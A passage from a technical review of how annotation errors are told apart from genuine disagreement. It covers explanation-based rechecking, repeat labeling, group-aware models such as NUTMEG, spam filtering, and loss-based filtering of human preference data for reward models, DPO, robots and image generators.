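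So a single error rate for a whole dataset can be misleading. These figures also leave out the most contentious cases, because the review covered only comments that all three annotators had agreed were toxic by implication. The annotators judged their own disagreements, so they may have been lenient about what counts as a valid reading.

### Letting a language model supply the reasons

Rechecking labels could take much less human work if a language model did it. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four models, two sizes of Llama and two of Qwen, take over both rounds of VariErr. Each model wrote explanations for every possible label of a sentence pair, then scored each explanation from 0 to 1. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a cutoff.

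The models could decline to explain a label, but on average they explained between 2.87 and 3.00 of the three possible labels for each pair, compared with 1.76 for the human annotators. The method therefore depends on the scoring step to reject bad explanations.

That step worked poorly at finding the human annotators' errors. Across 12 setups, average precision ranged from 13.6% to 26.8%, and four setups did worse than a random order. Only one setup, in which the larger Llama model read the explanations from all four models before scoring its own, beat the best training-dynamics score of 22.8%. GPT-4 had done better in the original study, but it was judging human explanations. All of these models are at least two years old and far less capable than current ones, so the scores probably understate what a language model could do now.

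Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing the flagged labels makes better training data. They trained two small models on VariErr with and without those labels, then compared the predictions with the answers of 100 crowdworkers on other sentence pairs:

| Training labels (RoBERTa model) | F1 (higher is better) | Distance from the crowd's split of answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All original labels | 0.625 | 0.167 |
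| Without errors that annotators identified | 0.613 | 0.247 |
| Without errors that language models identified (12 setups) | 0.629 to 0.676 | 0.159 to 0.279 |

Removing the labels that language models rejected raised F1 in all 24 comparisons across the two small models, but in 23 of them the predicted split of answers moved further from the crowd's actual split. Zuo and colleagues take the F1 gains as a sign that language models can improve a dataset more than human review does. However, a filter can help a model choose the most common answer while making it worse at predicting how many people disagree.

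More surprisingly, removing the labels that annotators had disowned made both measures worse. One possible reason is that other people may still give an answer that one person disowns, whether sincerely or by making the same mistake. Zuo and colleagues also warn that language models could introduce social biases and push out minority perspectives. They suggest keeping low-scoring labels as ambiguous cases for further review.

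### Asking the same person again

Annotators can label an item a second time without explaining their choices. Abercrombie and colleagues argue that researchers should measure how often annotators agree with themselves over time, as well as with one another.

This consistency puts a limit on random error. If an annotator with stable views slips with probability e on each yes-or-no label, the share of repeated items whose two labels differ is d = 2e(1 − e), as in the estimates by Gordon and colleagues. Solving for e gives

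e = [1 − √(1 − 2d)] / 2

In Bazaid and Zubiaga's study of sexism in Arabic comments, annotators changed their label on 6.6% of the comments they saw twice, which puts the slip rate e at about 3.4% per label. If all three annotators of a dialect had held the same view of every comment, slips at that rate would have produced disagreement on about 10% of the comments. They disagreed on 34.1%, so random slips can explain less than a third of the disagreement if the repeated comments were typical.

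The calculation can underestimate or overestimate error. If annotators remember their first answer, they will look more consistent than they are. If they change their minds, the calculation will count the change as error. It also misses any mistake that a person makes both times, such as misreading an instruction the same way.

Annotators may often change their minds while they are still learning a task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence in written dialogues. They labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the first 30 again. They used nearly the same number of labels on the 30 dialogues both times (1,821 and 1,816), but on average they kept only 65% of the original labels for a technique. The labels for techniques with clear behavioral signs, such as flattery, were fairly stable. Annotators kept only 41% of the "liking" labels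 and often replaced the others with a more specific technique.

A filter that treated every changed label as noise would discard many of these revisions, though some may be improvements. The annotators became more confident, and a language model given 30 of the relabeled dialogues as examples scored slightly higher than one given the original labels (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). This is weak evidence that the later labels were more accurate. The test labels came from the same annotators partway through the project, so the gain could also mean that the annotators had settled into shared habits.

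Two annotators can agree with each other more than with their own earlier scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were. On a subset of 250 texts, no correlation between different annotators' first scores was stronger than 0.24. When two of them scored the texts again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.678 with each other, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. Random slips around two fixed views would not produce this pattern if they were equally common in both rounds, so either the second scores were much less noisy or both annotators had moved toward a common standard.

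An expert's labels can be unstable as well. In the readings of Sumerian myths that Shvets compared, the expert divided the text in similar places each time, with agreement scores of 0.47 to 0.73 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The scores for the labels on those segments were only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had designed the labels, so unfamiliarity can't be the reason. Three families of language models scored 0.50 to 0.85 on the labels, but their runs were close together, while the expert's readings were weeks or months apart.

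Shvets suggests that if a supposedly human annotator's labels are as stable as the segment boundaries, they may have come from a model. A comparison with one reader is weak evidence for this, but it does show why consistency should not be used to measure accuracy, since nobody can say that the models read the myths more correctly than the expert did.

### Comparing annotators with their own group

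If people with a similar background give the same minority label, it is less likely to be a slip. NUTMEG, a statistical model by Ivey and colleagues, uses this idea. It needs several labels per item and a record of which group each annotator belongs to, and it assumes that labels arise as follows:

1. For each item, every group has its own true label, which may or may not differ from the other groups' labels.
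2. Annotator j pays attention to an item with probability θ_j.
3. An attentive annotator gives the group's true label.
4. An inattentive annotator picks a label according to personal habit, for example by choosing "no" most of the time.

Fitting the model then estimates the attention rates, habits and group labels that best explain the recorded data. Ivey and colleagues call the labels from step 4 "spam", whether they come from carelessness or bad faith.

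Suppose three annotators from group A call the online comment "not hateful", and two from group B call it "hateful". Let each annotator be attentive 80% of the time and otherwise guess evenly between the two labels, so that each gives their group's true label 90% of the time. A model that assumes one truth for everyone compares

- "not hateful" is true: 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.00729
- "hateful" is true: 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00081

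It gives "not hateful" a probability of 90% and treats both "hateful" labels as likely spam. NUTMEG estimates group B's label separately. The two labels have a probability of 0.9² = 0.81 if the group's true label is "hateful" and 0.1² = 0.01 if it isn't, so "hateful" has a probability of 99%. With only one annotator from group B, the figure would be 90%. If the two had disagreed, it would be 50%, and the labels would give no evidence of the group's view of this comment.

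Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 500 items, five labels per item, and 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group. As the groups disagreed on more items, five methods that assume each item has one correct label became less accurate about the minority's views, while NUTMEG still recovered both groups' views fairly well. NUTMEG was also better at identifying careless annotators. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, the older model it builds on.

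Capturing a small group's views accurately takes many more labels per item. Five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's views when it made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%. One reason is that many items get no labels from a small group. If annotators are chosen at random, a group that makes up 10% of the pool is absent from about 59% of items with five annotators each, and from about 21% with 15. Recruiting more people from that group would help more than collecting more labels from everyone.

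NUTMEG also overestimated how often the simulated groups disagreed when disagreement was rare, because a few spam labels from a small group can look like a shared opinion.

The simulations favor NUTMEG because they follow its assumptions that all attentive members of a group hold the same view and that each annotator's group is known. Real groups are less uniform. If gender defines the groups and a woman disagrees with most other women about a comment, NUTMEG will tend to treat her label as spam, just as a majority vote would treat it as a mistake.

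NUTMEG had mixed results on real data. Ivey and colleagues grouped annotators by gender, age, race or education and used NUTMEG to clean ratings of politeness and offensiveness. They then trained models to predict the distribution of each group's ratings. For politeness, the cleaned labels led to better predictions than either majority votes or the original individual labels. For offensiveness, no method was significantly better than another. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about what is offensive, but not along these demographic lines.

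When annotators' backgrounds are unknown, researchers could group them by how they label, as Belay and colleagues did. Ivey and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. However, several careless annotators with the same habit, such as always answering "no", could end up grouped together, and their habit could be mistaken for a genuine point of view.

### When spam looks like agreement

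Many projects remove careless annotators before they train anything, often by looking for people whose labels are unusual. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested what this does to data on which sincere people disagree. They considered 22 datasets and found only two that still included the people whom quality checks had identified as spammers:

| | DICES-350 | Survey of crowdworkers |
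|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate harmful language | Give opinions about crowdwork |
| Items | 350 | 16 |
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Known spammers | 19 | 40 |

Fleisig and colleagues ranked annotators with three methods (MACE, CrowdTruth, and average agreement with others) and removed those with the lowest scores. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES-350, MACE and the agreement score helped a little, and did best when they removed only the lowest 2% to 4% of annotators. Under every method, removing more people eventually moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators. They recommend removing fewer than 5%.

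The filters failed because they were designed to detect the wrong behavior. Most of the known spammers labeled much like everyone else. Those who stood out were less random than genuine annotators, because they gave nearly the same answer every time.

A spammer who always clicks "no" is hard to catch. Suppose 70% of sincere annotators answer "no" to each question and 30% answer "yes". Two randomly chosen sincere annotators agree 58% of the time, but the spammer agrees with a sincere annotator 70% of the time. A filter based on agreement would therefore rate the spammer above the average sincere annotator. Filtering by loss has the same weakness. Under an ideal model of the pooled labels, each of the spammer's answers has a loss of 0.357, while a sincere "yes" has a loss of 1.204. Repeating the questions would not help either, because the spammer would give the same answers.

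Tests with artificial spammers fit this explanation. All three filters worked well when the spammers clicked at random. When the spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and the agreement score failed on both datasets. MACE found every spammer on DICES-350 but failed on the survey.

This is a reason for caution about NUTMEG too. Its model allows for people who always give the same answer, but the spammers in its simulations answered at random, which is easier to detect. Fleisig and colleagues can't say how common each kind of spammer is, because they have only two datasets and the spammer labels may contain mistakes. They recommend adding evidence that doesn't depend on opinions, such as the time people spend on each item and their answers to questions with an indisputable answer.

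The methods in this table differ in cost, and each can confuse an opinion with an error in its own way:

| Method | Information it needs | What it can mistake for an error |
|---|---|---|
| Loss or training dynamics | Labels and a trained model | A rare opinion, or a correct label on a hard item |
| Label counts | Several labels per item | Any opinion that few annotators share |
| Review by the same annotator | Explanations and a second session | A defensible view that the person has since abandoned |
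| Review by other annotators | Explanations and several judges | A view that the judges don't share, or one with a poor explanation |
| Review by a language model | Explanations, from people or from a model | A view that the model finds implausible |
| Repeat labeling | A second label from the same person | A change of mind, or an improvement with practice |
| NUTMEG | Group membership and enough labels from each group | Disagreement with one's own group |
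| Spam filters based on labels | Many labels per annotator | A sincere annotator who often disagrees with others |

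## Loss-based filtering of human preference data

Developers train many language models, image generators and robots on human judgments of which of two outputs is better. People often disagree, so researchers have used the small-loss rule from image classification to clean the data. The rule depends on each item having a right answer, but a preference may not have one.

### The loss on a preference

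A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same request and a label that records which one an annotator chose. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, a network that gives each output a score r. In the usual setup, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, the gap between two scores determines the probability of the annotator's choice, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

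loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose a chatbot gives a detailed answer and a short one, and the reward model scores them 1.847 and 1. The gap is 0.847, so the model predicts that 70% of people will choose the detailed answer. Choosing the detailed answer gives a loss of 0.357 and choosing the short one gives a loss of 1.204, the same losses as for the online comment that split its annotators 70/30. An annotator who chooses the short answer may have misclicked, or may like short answers.

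The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and derives the scores from the chatbot's own probabilities. Its loss has the same form as the reward model's loss.

Wang and colleagues take low agreement between labelers as a sign of incorrect and ambiguous labels. They cite agreement rates of about 63% between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and their crowdworkers, and 73% among labelers at OpenAI. But if 84% of labelers preferred the same response in every pair and 16% preferred the other, two labelers picked at random would also agree 73% of the time, without any mistakes.

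### Flipping the least expected choices

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. They defined the strength of a preference as the average gap r_chosen − r_rejected across the ten models. A negative strength means that the models, on average, favor the answer the annotator rejected. Here are three of their examples, with the loss that each average gap implies:

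| Request | Preference strength | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A singer's home address (the annotator preferred a refusal) | 9.16 | 0.0001 |
| Help with a running routine (both answers asked what kind) | 0.0027 | 0.69 |
| How to study for a test | −5.86 | 5.86 |

About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative preference strength. To check the labels, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label a validation set too. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest strength.

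A reward model trained only on the weakest fifth of the training pairs did worse than random guessing on the validation set. After Wang and colleagues flipped those labels, a model trained on the same pairs did much better. They took this as further evidence that the labels were wrong. But they had chosen these pairs because the labels contradicted the reward models' predictions, so a model trained on them would learn the reverse of the common pattern whether the labels were mistakes or came from people with an unusual but consistent taste.

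The validation results can also be read in two ways. On the original human labels, models trained on every label as recorded did better than models trained with the suspect labels flipped or softened. When GPT-4 supplied the validation labels, the models trained with corrected labels were more stable and did better overall. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models trained without correction had overfitted to noise. But the correction may instead have made the reward model worse at predicting some real human preferences.

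The corrected reward models did produce better chatbots by GPT-4's judgment. The improvement was large for harmful requests and smaller for ordinary ones.

### Divided preferences are hard to filter

Other methods drop the suspect pairs. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training a language model and removing the pairs with the highest loss, typically the top 20%. The paper first shows why the ordinary DPO loss is a poor guide to which pairs to remove.

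Suppose people prefer one answer 60/40, and 30% of the labels then get flipped at random. The recorded share for the more popular answer is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

If people split about 54/46 between two answers, an ideal model would give the two possible labels losses of 0.62 and 0.78, which are hard to tell apart. Under Liang and colleagues' formula, a model still in training ranks these labels reliably only if its probabilities are within 4 percentage points of the ideal ones. For a 95/5 split, the margin would be 18 points. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, among the fifth of pairs with the highest DPO loss, only about 34% had flipped labels.

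The proposed remedy adds a second term to the loss, the probability the model assigns to the opposite choice. This term cannot exceed 1, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has less influence on training. With the new loss, flipped labels made up 60% of the top fifth.

The new term also exaggerates majorities. Liang and colleagues prove that it is smallest when the model gives the more popular answer a probability of 1, whether people prefer that answer 60/40 or 99/1. Random flips therefore don't change the result, provided that they affect fewer than half the labels. They keep some of the ordinary loss, partly because its softer probabilities might avoid discrimination against minorities. But in their main experiments, the new term has 14 times the weight of the ordinary loss. At that setting, an ideal model would turn a 60/40 preference into roughly 88/12, even before the filter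 removes anything.

The filter itself added little when no labels had been deliberately flipped. On a set of chatbot preferences with 40% of the labels flipped, dropping high-loss pairs raised the trained model's win rate against an older model, again judged by GPT-4, from 86.3% to 88.1%. Without the added flips, the win rate rose from 89.2% to 89.4%.

### Three reward models in a circle

Robots can also learn from preferences, with annotators comparing two short clips of a robot's movements. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models on such comparisons. In each batch, every model passes the 60% of pairs with the lowest loss to the next model, and the third passes its selection to the first. This extends the exchange between two networks in Co-teaching. The robot also learns by imitating one to three expert demonstrations.

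Huang and colleagues tested the method in simulation, using a scripted annotator that knew the true reward for each clip and flipping between 20% and 40% of its labels. With 40% flipped, a robot trained without filtering never learned to press a button reliably. Selection by three models raised its success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. On a hammer task, having each model select its own training pairs worked worse than the circle but better than no selection.

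On the hammer task, selection increased the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80%. Since the method keeps 60% of the pairs, it retained roughly 80% of the correct labels and 30% of the wrong ones.

These tasks suit the small-loss rule because the robot has a definite goal and every flipped label is an error. Huang and colleagues also tried labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash, an AI model that compared images of the robot. For opening a drawer, 36.4% of its labels were wrong, but the robot still succeeded about 90% of the time. On the other two tasks, up to half the labels were wrong, which is no better than chance, and the method performed poorly.

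### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Machine labels are cheap enough that a filter can spend human effort only where it is needed. In the system that Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) describe in *Preference VLM*, an AI model that relates images to text labels pairs of robot clips, and the reward model's loss on each label decides what happens next:

- Below a lower cutoff, the system keeps the machine's label.
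- Above an upper cutoff of 6.91, it flips the label automatically. At that loss, the reward model gives the label a probability of 0.1%.
- Between the two, it sends a random sample of the pairs to people, as far as the budget allows.

The human labels help train both the reward model and the machine labeler. On five simulated tasks, the system matched or beat an established method, PEBBLE, using 1,000 human labels where PEBBLE used 2,000. When Ghosh and colleagues reused a labeler they had already adapted to a similar task, 500 human labels were enough.

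Filtering machine labels without any human ones did not work. The reward model learned from bad labels, and a filter based on its losses then amplified the mistakes.

Ghosh and colleagues' system flips labels mainly to correct machine-generated ones, which don't express an opinion worth preserving. Its middle category, doubtful pairs that a person reviews before any label changes, could also be useful for human preferences. But if the choice is a matter of taste, one reviewer only adds another opinion. Asking the original annotator again would be a better way to find out whether the first choice was a mistake.

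### Matching labels to similar answers

A newer method looks at similar answers as well as the loss. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, train a reward model on ratings of single answers, which they reduce to "high" or "low". Optimal transport is a way to match two collections of items at the lowest total cost. Here, one collection holds the recorded labels and the other holds the model's predictions. Matching the label of answer i with the prediction for answer j costs

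distance between the answers + loss of label i under prediction j

The distance is small when the two answers have similar meanings. Ordinary optimal transport matches all the data, but Pan and colleagues match only a fixed share, so the labels that match worst drop out of training. A label stays in training if it fits the model's predictions for that answer or for similar ones.

They flipped some of the training labels in three datasets, left the test labels alone, and compared the method with 15 others designed for noisy labels. These are the mean squared errors on the test labels for ordinary training, Co-teaching and the new method (lower is better):

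| Dataset | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.080 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.057 |

Co-teaching beat ordinary training only slightly, while optimal transport had the lowest error on all three datasets. Its two new features, considering the similarity between answers and leaving some labels unmatched, both helped. On HelpSteer, the error was 0.067 with only the first feature and 0.065 with only the second. The method worked best when the share of labels it matched was roughly 1 minus the noise rate, so it still needs an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

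Language models trained on the new reward scores were also somewhat safer. One scored 0.745 on a test of responses to harmful requests, compared with 0.727 after ordinary reward training.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent across similar answers than wrong ones. A sincere minority preference can lack that consistency, because most people who rated similar answers will have disagreed with it.

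### What flipped labels can test

When researchers flip labels themselves, they know that every flipped label is an error, but they still don't know which of the remaining labels are errors and which are unusual preferences.

Suppose 1,000 labels divide 80/20 by taste, and a researcher then flips 20% of them at random. Now 160 of the 800 majority labels look like minority labels, and 160 of the 200 minority labels are unchanged. A filter that drops every apparent minority label removes 320, half of them errors and half sincere choices. If the test measures agreement with the majority, the filter looks like a complete success. A researcher who checked the dropped labels would notice the 160 that nobody had flipped, but couldn't tell whether they were opinions or mistakes that were already in the data.

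The main measures in these studies don't count such losses. For robots, the measure is whether they complete a task. For chatbots, GPT-4 often gives one verdict on each comparison. Pan and colleagues measure errors against the original labels, but they chose datasets that seemed to have few wrong ones. Cleanlab, a tool based on Northcutt and colleagues' work, flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer. It flagged 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another collection of human preferences, and Pan and colleagues left both out of the main experiments. They interpret the flags as noise, but a rate near 50% could also mean that the model could barely predict these preferences.

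More realistic errors would make the tests harder, but they would not solve this problem. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object to flipping every label with the same probability, because annotators are more likely to slip on some pairs than on others. Their method estimates a separate flip probability ε for each pair from the length of the answers, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the gap between the reward scores. If p is the probability of a choice before any flips, the probability of recording it is

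(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p)

When the estimated ε is above one half, training pushes the model toward the opposite of the recorded choice.

But as with the online comment, the recorded labels alone can't determine both p and ε. Xu and colleagues assume a single general model of human intentions and attribute noise to outside causes such as distraction or tampering. Under that assumption, a consistent minority taste can look like a high flip rate.

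A better test would use pairs whose annotators had reviewed their choices. Researchers could then count both the admitted mistakes and the confirmed minority preferences that a filter removes.

### The case for following the majority

Some researchers deliberately reduce the influence of minority preferences. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, train image generators on people's choices between two pictures. They use "minority" for both mistakes and sincere but unusual tastes, and argue that both make a model worse at serving the general public. In one example, where the prompt asked for a girl who used to be a cat, the dataset's annotator preferred one picture, but 18 of the 25 people Zhang and colleagues asked preferred the other.

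There is a good argument for this approach when a model has to give everyone the same kind of picture. If it always follows the 18, it satisfies 72% of people. If it instead produces each style as often as people prefer it, without knowing who is asking, it satisfies about 60% (0.72² + 0.28²).

Even without a filter, an ideal reward model trained on all 25 choices would give the left picture the higher score. Zhang and colleagues argue for intervening because minority labels make it harder for a real model to learn the common preference.

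Their method, Adaptive-DPO, compares the current model with averaged copies from earlier in training. For each pair, it calculates how strongly the copies disagree with the label (c) and how much their predictions vary (s). The pair's weight is

weight = 1 / (1 + k c s)

where k is 10 for the smaller of their two image models. If c is 0.8 and s is 0.5, the weight is 0.2. If c is 0.2 and s is 0.1, the weight is 0.83. Because the formula multiplies the two numbers, a label that all the copies reject by nearly the same margin keeps most of its weight. A second part of the loss asks the model to be more confident about pairs that look like majority preferences.

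The smaller model's average score from ImageReward, which rates images automatically, was −0.15 before preference training, 0.16 after ordinary DPO and 0.43 after Adaptive-DPO. The larger model gained less from the new method, scoring 0.87 with ordinary DPO and 0.95 with Adaptive-DPO. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels, the smaller model's score fell to 0.00 with ordinary DPO but only to 0.34 with their method.

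Zhang and colleagues concede that random flips differ from real minority labels, which may depend on how difficult the comparison is, so they also tested on the original data. But the automatic judges give each picture one score for all viewers. These scores can show that the pictures improved by a common standard, which was their aim, but not how the change affected people who preferred the other style.

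### Whose preferences the model should serve

The argument for following the majority is weaker when annotators judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. Someone who dislikes a picture can ask for another, but an answer that most people consider harmless may still harm a particular group. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied how annotators make these judgments using DICES-350, the ratings of chatbot conversations on which Fleisig and colleagues had tested spam filters.

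A short set of rules was fitted for each annotator to predict when that person will call an answer unsafe. For example, a rule might require both a false claim and a chatbot that changes the subject. Comparing these rules with those for expert labels revealed several kinds of disagreement. Some annotators had apparently misunderstood the task, because they marked safe answers as unsafe when the user had said something harmful. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the instructions were unclear about whether that was acceptable. Minority labels in these data therefore include both errors and defensible judgments.

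Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. For example, one answer recommended tea for a cough, which could pass as medical advice. College-educated annotators considered it unsafe, while those with a high school education or less considered it safe. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations the group called unsafe but the overall majority called safe. A model trained only on the overall majority label would not learn that these groups objected.

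Oesterling and colleagues' evidence is about voting. They did not test a loss-based filter or train a chatbot on the filtered labels, so the study doesn't measure how many group views such a filter would remove. Such a filter carries a similar risk in theory, because a model of the pooled labels gives a small group's objections a high loss. The group labels are themselves majority votes, so they hide disagreement within each group. The data also seem to include the 19 known spammers.

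Whether to reduce the influence of minority preferences depends on whose preferences the model should serve. A company that wants one default style for its image generator can reasonably follow the 18 people who preferred the left picture. If it wants the generator to adapt to each user, the other seven choices are useful data, especially if the company recorded who made them.

When judging safety, developers have to decide how much weight to give one group's objection. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's, so that an answer counts as unsafe if any of these groups would flag it. This would protect views that a vote discards, but would probably also make a chatbot refuse more requests that most people consider harmless.
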